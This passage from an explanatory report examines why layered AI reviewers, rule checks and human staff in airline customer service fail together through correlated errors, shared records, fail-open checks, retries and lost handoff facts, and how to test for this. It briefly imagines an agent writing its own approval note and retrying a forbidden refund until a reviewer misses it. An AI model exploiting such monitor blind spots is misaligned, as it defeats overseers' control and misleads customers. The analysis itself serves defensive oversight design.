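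The problem gets worse as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions by chance alone. They build on an older measure called error consistency, which subtracts chance agreement:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Here "observed" is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if they were independent. For two models with 90% accuracy, the expected share is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. If the observed share is 91%, k is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. For two models with 50% accuracy, an observed share of only 75% gives the same k. When both models are equally accurate, k equals r.

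Goel and colleagues improved on this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its first choice. They then divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

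They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. This association doesn't prove that the similarity caused the higher marks.

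### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks only at questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they gave the same answer. This excludes cases where the models agree because both are right.

| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
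|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a generous comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract even unrelated models.

Using models from different companies makes less difference than one might hope. After accounting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed about 2 points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on HuggingFace. Accuracy had a larger effect than company on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often.

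Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two. A company that bought one as the agent and the other as the reviewer might have thought it had two different models.

When the agent and the reviewer are both wrong, the reviewer will probably still object if its wrong answer differs from the agent's. But many customer-service decisions, such as whether a passenger qualifies for a refund, have only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

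Suppose the agent and the reviewer would each decide 4% of 10,000 refund requests wrongly, and the reviewer approves any decision that matches its own. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would miss only 16 of the agent's 400 errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would miss 208, just over half, even though it would decide 96% of all requests correctly.

### Choosing models that differ

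Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together without testing them on the task itself. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using file compression. A compression program saves space by storing repeated patterns only once, so two texts that share patterns take up less space together than separately. If C is the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

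(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

The researchers then removed the part of this distance caused by the models using different characters, which left differences in how they put text together. Finally, they tested whether the models that differed most in this way shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks.

Shared failure was lower in pairs that differed more, falling from 0.167 in the least different fifth to 0.086 in the most different fifth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. After accounting for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning, the rank correlation between difference and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly so on only four. Shared failure was about the same for the pairs whose answers differed most and least in meaning (0.139 and 0.141).

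The method is promising because a company can use it without access to a model's weights. But the association is modest, and even the most different pairs of models shared more failures than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools or company data, and they did not show that choosing a more different pair makes a system more reliable.

These studies and the earlier results on models that review their own work give a company good reason to expect any two models to share some failures, and closely related models to share more. None of the studies measured r for two reviewers of customer-service replies.

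### One outdated page

Two models would fail together if they read the same wrong document, even if they never otherwise made the same mistake. Suppose the airline used to let bereaved passengers claim a refund within 90 days of their flight. It ended the rule in March but left the old page in its internal knowledge base. When the passenger asks about a refund, the agent retrieves that page and promises one.

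The support check finds the promise in the retrieved text and passes it. The reviewer model, built by another developer, reads the same passage and approves it too. The passenger then asks for a person, and the employee opens the same page and confirms the promise. A rule check might refuse the payment when the passenger claims it, but only if someone has updated the code, and by then both the agent and the employee have made the promise.

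Every layer worked correctly given the information it had. A better model wouldn't help, because it would report the same old rule. This is how the second pattern in the table of 400 errors arises. If the 44 errors that every reviewer misses all come from one old page, adding a third reviewer cuts the errors that get through from 48 to 45, while correcting the page cuts them to about four.

A second source can help. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule, so a check against that page could have caught its mistake.

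The layers also share customer records, such as the one with the wrong purchase date mentioned earlier. They share the conversation, from which PolicyGuard's reviewer picked up the false claim about a gift card, and the wording of the policy, much as the 48 programs shared a specification.

Two sources are separate only if an error can enter one without entering the other, so a company has to trace where each fact was first recorded. If the reviewer searches its own database, but a program copies the agent's database into it every night, an outdated page in the agent's database will also appear in the reviewer's.

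### Purchase order, receipt and invoice

Accountants have long dealt with this problem through separation of duties, which means that no single employee can order goods, confirm that they arrived and pay for them. Someone who wants to pay a false bill then needs a colleague's help, and an honest mistake goes through only if a colleague who does a different job and works from different documents also misses it.

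Three-way matching applies the same idea to documents. Before paying a supplier, a clerk compares the purchase order, the warehouse's receipt and the supplier's invoice. Suppose the invoice is for 100 chairs, but the purchase order and the receipt both show 80. A second clerk who reread only the invoice would find nothing wrong, because the arithmetic is correct and the letterhead is real. A clerk can catch the mistake only by comparing the invoice with a record that the supplier didn't write.

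*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies this principle to AI systems that approve payments and concludes that counting independent sources can work better than counting votes.

An airline could match refunds in a similar way. If a passenger asks for a refund for a cancelled flight, the booking system shows that they had a ticket, the operations system shows that the airline cancelled the flight, and the payment system shows what they paid and whether they have already been refunded. Ordinary code can compare the three records. The agent's summary adds no evidence, since the agent wrote it from the same records.

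Separation of duties also limits what the agent may write to records the reviewer relies on. If the agent can add the note "supervisor approved the refund" to a booking, it can supply the approval for its own request.

The same applies to the people who maintain the system. If one employee updates the policy page and then writes the tests for the rule check from that page, any mistake on the page will end up in the tests too. A colleague who writes the tests from the original management decision might notice the mistake.

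Separate records often disagree for innocent reasons, so matching them can block refunds that passengers are entitled to. For example, the operations system may take an hour to record a cancellation, and the code would block those refunds until it does. Matching also works only where a record contains the answer, which is never the case for an exception like our passenger's.

### What pairs of layers have in common

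The failures below can get past both layers in a pair, even when each layer works as designed.

| Pair of layers | What they share | A failure that passes both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent following its system prompt, and a reviewer on the same model | Model weights, policy text, conversation | A refund for an insured passenger because the model wrongly counts a father's death as a health reason |
| Agent, and a reviewer from another developer | Policy text, conversation, probably some training data | A decision based on the most tempting misreading of an ambiguous rule |
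| Grounding and support check | The retrieved passage | An accurate account of an outdated rule |
| Topic classifier and scope limit | The list of permitted subjects | Unsafe advice on a permitted subject, such as replacing the plug on an extension cord |
| Rule check, and a reviewer that reads the records | The customer's records | A refund allowed because the purchase date in the database is wrong |
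| Rule check, and a reviewer that sees only changes to records | The tool call that triggers both | A refund promised in plain text, with no tool call |
| Agent, and a model that detects distress | The customer's typed words | A vulnerable customer who writes calmly and never reaches a person |
| Reviewer and employee, both relying on the agent's summary | The agent's summary | A refusal because the summary wrongly says "no insurance" |
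| Rule check, and an employee who follows the staff manual | The policy document behind the code and the manual | A valid request refused under a rule that the company has dropped |

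## Arranging the layers and testing them as one system

The number of shared failures that reach customers also depends on how a company connects its layers. Their order determines which layers check a case, and a reviewer that times out won't catch any errors.

### One refund request through every layer

Suppose the airline has every layer described so far, and our passenger has just asked for a refund because their father died. The table shows where each layer runs and what the software does with its result.

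| Layer and what it checks | If it passes | If it blocks | If it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier: the incoming message | The agent continues | The customer gets a fixed reply and a button for reaching a person | The agent continues under its own scope limit |
| Handover detector: signs of a death, fraud or distress | The agent continues | Code marks the case for an employee | Every reply includes the button |
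| Rule check: each tool call | Lookups run, and changes go to the reviewer | The agent gets the reason, and code transfers the case if an employee can waive the rule | No change runs, and an employee gets the case |
| Reviewer: each change that passed the rule check | The software makes the change | The agent may correct it once, then an employee gets the case | The change waits for an employee |
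| Support check and reviewer: the draft reply | The customer gets the reply | The agent redrafts once, then the customer gets a fixed text and an employee | The customer gets a fixed text and the button |
| Escalation: the transfer itself | Code tells the customer about the transfer | Nothing should be able to block it | Code offers a callback and keeps the case open |

The detector recognises the death and marks the case for an employee. The agent still looks up the booking so the employee gets a useful note. Suppose it then misreads the policy and requests a cancellation. The rule check blocks the request and returns the reason. The agent drafts a reply that declines the refund but adds that the airline usually makes exceptions. The reviewer blocks this draft, the agent removes that claim, and the second draft passes. Code then puts the case in the queue for employees who can waive the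 rule.

The rule check runs before the reviewer because it is faster and cheaper, and the reviewer then only has to judge what code can't settle. The same rules should also run before the agent asks a customer to confirm a change, as the promised Mastercard refund in the LedgerAgent test showed.

### Checks that run alongside the agent

Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, describes a similar arrangement in *Designing layered guardrails for reliable AI agents* (Bae, 2025). One model looks for customers trying to manipulate the agent. It runs while the agent is writing and can hold back the final reply and certain actions. A "supervisor" model checks the finished reply just before delivery and can revise it or start an escalation. After each conversation, another system reviews the transcript against the company's criteria.

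This is a vendor's description of its own product, with no error rates, response times or independent results. The order makes sense, but two details need testing. The agent applies the escalation rules as part of its own reasoning, so a misunderstanding could affect both the reply and the decision to escalate. The review afterwards is also automatic, so it may miss the same errors that the supervisor misses.

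A check can safely run in parallel with the agent as long as the agent does nothing irreversible before the check finishes. The agent can look up a booking in the meantime, but it can't send a reply or change a record. A check on the whole reply can't start until the draft is complete, so a company that uses one can't display replies word by word as the model writes them.

Running checks in parallel may save less time than avoiding corrections. Our passenger's case took four agent calls (the lookup, the cancellation request and two drafts) and two reviews of the reply. If an agent call takes 2 seconds and a review takes 1.5, the passenger waits 11 seconds. A correct first draft would save 3.5 seconds, while running a topic classifier in parallel instead of first might save a tenth of a second.

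*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports Uber's measurements of a deployed scope check, which runs on each message before the agent gets it and on each reply before the customer does. Both checks use the same small open model, which answers with a single token meaning allow or block. About 93% of the input is the same for every call, so the servers can reuse most of the computation. Not counting network delays, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds. Uber reports that in production the system blocks less than 1% of what it should allow and allows less than 2% of what it should block.

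These are the company's own figures. The checks don't inspect tool calls. In the researchers' benchmark, the system also blocked 92% of messages that combined a proper request with an improper one. The airline could instead send these messages to the agent with a note about which part to decline.

Slower channels leave more time for review. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent deployed in a chat where customers don't expect an instant answer. The agent had to complete 95% of its responses within 90 seconds, including queueing and tool calls, and it met this target every day for about five weeks. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the interactions they assessed, compared with 25.9% in a control group. They found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments. The improvement followed further training of the agent, so it isn't evidence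 for any particular layer. Critical errors were much rarer than errors overall, so a company should count them separately.

### When a check breaks down

A check can time out, lose its connection or return something the software can't read. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language models, distinguishes fail-closed systems, which block the request when this happens, from fail-open systems, which skip the broken check and carry on.

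Failing closed is the obvious choice where a mistake is permanent, as when confidential data leaks. *PolicyGuard: Prompt-Configurable Semantic DLP for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool, separate from the airline reviewer of the same name, that screens programmers' prompts for such data. It blocks a prompt if the classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns an error or gives an unreadable or unknown verdict. A false alarm only inconveniences the programmer.

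Failing open is risky partly because it is hard to notice. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), an automated system that made decisions about shipments labelled a case "default-pass" whenever its language model failed to give a usable answer. In one test run, the system sent 13.5% of cases to the model, and every call returned a server error. The test program didn't log the model calls, so the researchers had to work out from the recorded reasons that the model hadn't assessed any of the cases. A company's logs should record "not checked" separately from "approved", and an alarm should sound when the share of unchecked cases rises.

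In customer service, a third option is to hand the case to a person. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes software for sorting patients by urgency from symptoms described in Kinyarwanda. If its model is missing or fails, the software tells staff to assess the patient themselves and records no urgency. An earlier version fell back on matching keywords and sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message, although the researchers no longer have reproducible figures for this. They removed the fallback because staff wouldn't assess a patient whom the software seemed to have assessed already.

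However, the airline can't send every customer to an employee. If the reply reviewer fails for an hour in which 1,000 customers write, the 14 employees in the earlier staffing example can handle only 70 of them. What the airline does should depend on what the broken check protects. Refunds can wait, but the agent can still send prewritten answers about baggage sizes and opening hours because employees have already approved the text. The available employees should handle urgent or unusual problems.

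### After a block

Every retry gives a wrong proposal another chance to get through. Suppose an agent keeps proposing the same forbidden refund, and the reviewer misses it with probability m each time, independently of its earlier verdicts. The chance that the refund gets through within n attempts is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With a miss rate of 20%, the chance of at least one miss is 36% after two attempts, 49% after three and 67% after five. A reviewer that always gives the same verdict on the same input wouldn't have this problem, and neither would a rule check, because code returns the same answer until the records change. Most model reviewers are probably somewhere between giving independent verdicts and repeating the same one.

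The limit of one corrected attempt, suggested earlier for escalation, therefore also protects against the reviewer's inconsistency. The software should count attempts by booking and type of action, so that an agent can't reset the count by rewording its request or changing the refund by a dollar.

The agent doesn't need to try again after every block. If a rule has no exceptions, the agent can explain it, and the customer can still use the button. If the rule check allows a cancellation but the reviewer objects because the policy is ambiguous, another attempt won't make the policy clearer, so an employee should decide the case.

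### Facts lost between agents

Some companies split the agent into several models, with one to talk to the customer, another to look up information and a third to decide what to do. Each model then needs fewer tools and shorter instructions, but the one that decides may never receive a fact that another has found.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested this with simulated identity and money-laundering checks at a bank. They created 100 variants of five cases and ran them with three arrangements: a single agent, a chain of three agents (intake, research and decision), and a coordinator that assigns work to specialists. Each agent in the chain passed only a written summary to the next, and the specialists passed only written reports to the coordinator. All three arrangements had the same tools and policy.

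The table covers cases in which some part of the system found an important fact that then had to pass through two handoffs. It shows how often the summaries left that fact out.

| Model | Single agent | Chain of three | Coordinator and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent automatically scores zero for lost facts because it has no summary that could omit them. With Qwen, the coordinator arrangement found more of these facts than the single agent did but lost most of them.

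The losses caused both missed and needless escalations. In one case, a company has a hidden owner whom the bank must screen. If the summary omits the owner, nobody screens them and the case never reaches a person. In another, a customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position requires extra checks, but a different birth date and nationality show that they aren't the same person. If the summary omits those details, the deciding agent escalates the case needlessly.

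Something similar could happen to our passenger. An intake agent might summarise their message as "wants a refund for Thursday's flight, economy, no insurance". The summary is accurate, but the refund agent can't tell from it that the case needs an employee. If the agent's reviewer reads only the same summary, it will approve a polite refusal.

This study is useful mainly for showing how the failure happens. The counts are small, and the two models differ so much that it is hard to predict how large the loss would be in a newer system. Only eight of the 596 main runs achieved the correct result within policy, so these agents were poor at the task even before any fact went missing. The researchers detected losses by searching the summaries for particular words, which might have counted some paraphrases as losses.

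Li and Wang suggest fixing in advance what a summary must contain, but didn't test this. In the airline's system, code could attach "death in the family" to the case as soon as the detector finds it, so no agent can drop it. The reviewer should also get the original messages.

### Switching layers off and planting errors

Companies often measure each layer separately. At NatWest, Atreya and colleagues found that checks on incoming messages detected over 98% of manipulation attempts and hate speech, and checks on replies detected over 95% of invented content. These are good results, but separate scores don't show how often a mistake gets past every layer.

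One way to measure what each layer adds is to run the same cases with every layer on, then repeat the run with one layer off at a time. The extra errors that get through are those the layer catches and the other layers miss, and the false blocks that disappear are those it causes. These tests should use simulated customers or recorded cases, not live refunds.

The results can mislead when layers overlap. In the earlier example of two reviewers with correlated misses, 48 of 400 wrong replies got past both. Switching off either reviewer would raise this to 80, so each seems to prevent only 32 errors. But switching off both would let all 400 through, so a company that removed two layers because each seemed to add little could see far more errors than it expected.

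For single replies, the company can compare combinations of layers without running each one separately. It has every layer check every draft, even after another has blocked it, and saves all the results. It can then calculate the outcome of any combination from the log. This works less well for whole conversations, because a block changes what the agent does next. Uber uses a related method for new versions of its scope check. Each new version is first run on a sample of real traffic without affecting anyone, and then takes effect for a limited share of traffic.

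The company can test the system more directly by planting known errors. It can choose them by looking at which pairs of layers share a source. Examples include an outdated policy page, a wrong purchase date or a promise with no tool call. The company runs each case with every layer on and records which errors reach the simulated customer.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents by making the software they call return faulty results without an error message. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. Adding a reviewer that read the same results barely changed this (73.8%). When a model judge could block answers, 70.8% were still wrong.

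The researchers also gave the judge results from extra queries that checked the count independently, but only let it advise the agent. This left 71.2% wrong, because the agents usually reported the count even after a warning. Their system, SilentGuard, combines independent evidence with enforcement. When a quarter of the runs had a fault, wrong answers made up 3.3% of the answers given with SilentGuard and 24.6% with no guard. If the researchers had tested only the addition of evidence or only the addition of enforcement, it would have looked nearly worthless.

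Planted errors only cover failures that someone has thought of. The number of planted errors also matters, because even if the layers catch 50 out of 50, the true miss rate for errors of that kind could still be as high as about 6%.

### Reading what the layers approved

To find unexpected errors, people have to read conversations that every layer approved. The reviewer model's records show how many replies it blocked, but can't identify the bad replies it missed, because it marked them as correct.

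In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured these misses in a cascade, where a cheap model answers first and a stronger one reviews the answer and replaces it if necessary. They used mathematics problems because they could check the answers against a key that the reviewer never saw.

GPT-4o mini's miss rate as the reviewer rose from 12% when the answering model had half a billion parameters to 55% when it had 14 billion. The rate was about the same for the three largest answering models. It probably rose because better models make more convincing mistakes.

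An airline could therefore improve its agent and still send customers more wrong replies. Suppose the old agent gets 500 of 10,000 replies wrong and the new one only 150. If the reviewer's miss rate rises from 12% to 55%, the number of wrong replies that reach customers rises from 60 to about 83. Most upgrades are smaller than the step from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, but a company should measure its reviewer's miss rate again whenever it changes the agent.

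A stronger reviewer missed far fewer errors but rejected some correct answers. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 missed about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's mistakes, compared with 42% for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

Rajput and colleagues also retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on corrections of the answers its reviewer had rejected, which made the model worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, whereas it stayed near 13% without retraining. The reviewer's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% during retraining because the reviewer was judging answers that it had mostly already approved.

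The size of that gap may not be typical, because it comes from a single training run that went badly, on school mathematics, with older models, in a preprint from a small company called AltSlate Labs. A customer-service reviewer also has records to check answers against. But any company that measures its error rate with its own reviewer won't count the errors that reviewer misses.

A random sample of approved replies gives an independent estimate of how many errors the layers miss. Suppose the layers approve 9,600 replies a day, and employees check 300 of them and find three errors. That is 1%, or about 96 errors a day, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 280. A larger sample narrows the interval. Few replies involve refunds, but refund errors are expensive, so the company should sample those replies separately. Employees should also check the records, because the transcript alone won't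 show whether a refund went through as the agent claimed.

Random audits are better for measuring errors than for fixing them. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, auditing 40% of all items and retraining on the results only lowered the final error rate from 25% to 22%, because most of the audits went to cases the reviewer already handled well.

Uber reduces how much people have to read by having a stronger model label interactions without seeing the scope check's decision. People then settle the disagreements and read a sample of the cases where the two models agreed. That sample is essential because errors that both models miss appear only in those cases.

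### Errors in the tests themselves

Public benchmarks let a company compare its system with others, but their verdicts contain errors too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, the audit that supplied the $708 example near the beginning, had three experts review 496 tasks from four benchmarks of tool use, including the retail part of τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%. The benchmarks had failed some agents that did the task correctly and passed others that didn't finish it. On one of the other benchmarks, which uses a language model as the judge, 23 evaluations of the same setup gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

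Faulty tasks can also hide how good the best agents are. Yano and colleagues repaired six airline tasks while translating them into Japanese. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% on the original English versions of those six tasks and 77.8% on the repaired Japanese versions. Its score on the tasks that were translated but not repaired fell from 95.1% to 85.4%, so the translation doesn't explain the rise.

A benchmark with valid tasks can still leave much of a policy untested. In another paper titled *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) of IBM Research had two language models assess the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench. The models found that only 31% and 46% of the policy's rules, respectively, had at least three tasks in which the customer asked for something the rule forbids. They also gave low marks for how well the expected outcomes matched the policy. The researchers caution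 that these marks partly reflect how briefly the benchmark describes the outcomes, so they don't show how many tasks are faulty.

The grading program can be wrong even when the tasks are sound. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined Princeton's HAL leaderboard, where a general-purpose agent was 13 points behind an agent built for the original airline benchmark. The program graded only conversations that ended in a certain way. The general agent's often ended differently, so the program graded only 51% of them, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded every conversation by the same rule, the gap disappeared. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning.

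This matters for testing safeguards because a layer can change how conversations end. In that benchmark, a transfer to a person ends the conversation and triggers grading, so a new escalation rule could raise the score just because the program grades more of the conversations. A company should report the share of conversations graded with and without the layer, and use the same version of the grading program for both. The version matters because a later release of τ²-bench changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old conversations, 77 verdicts changed.
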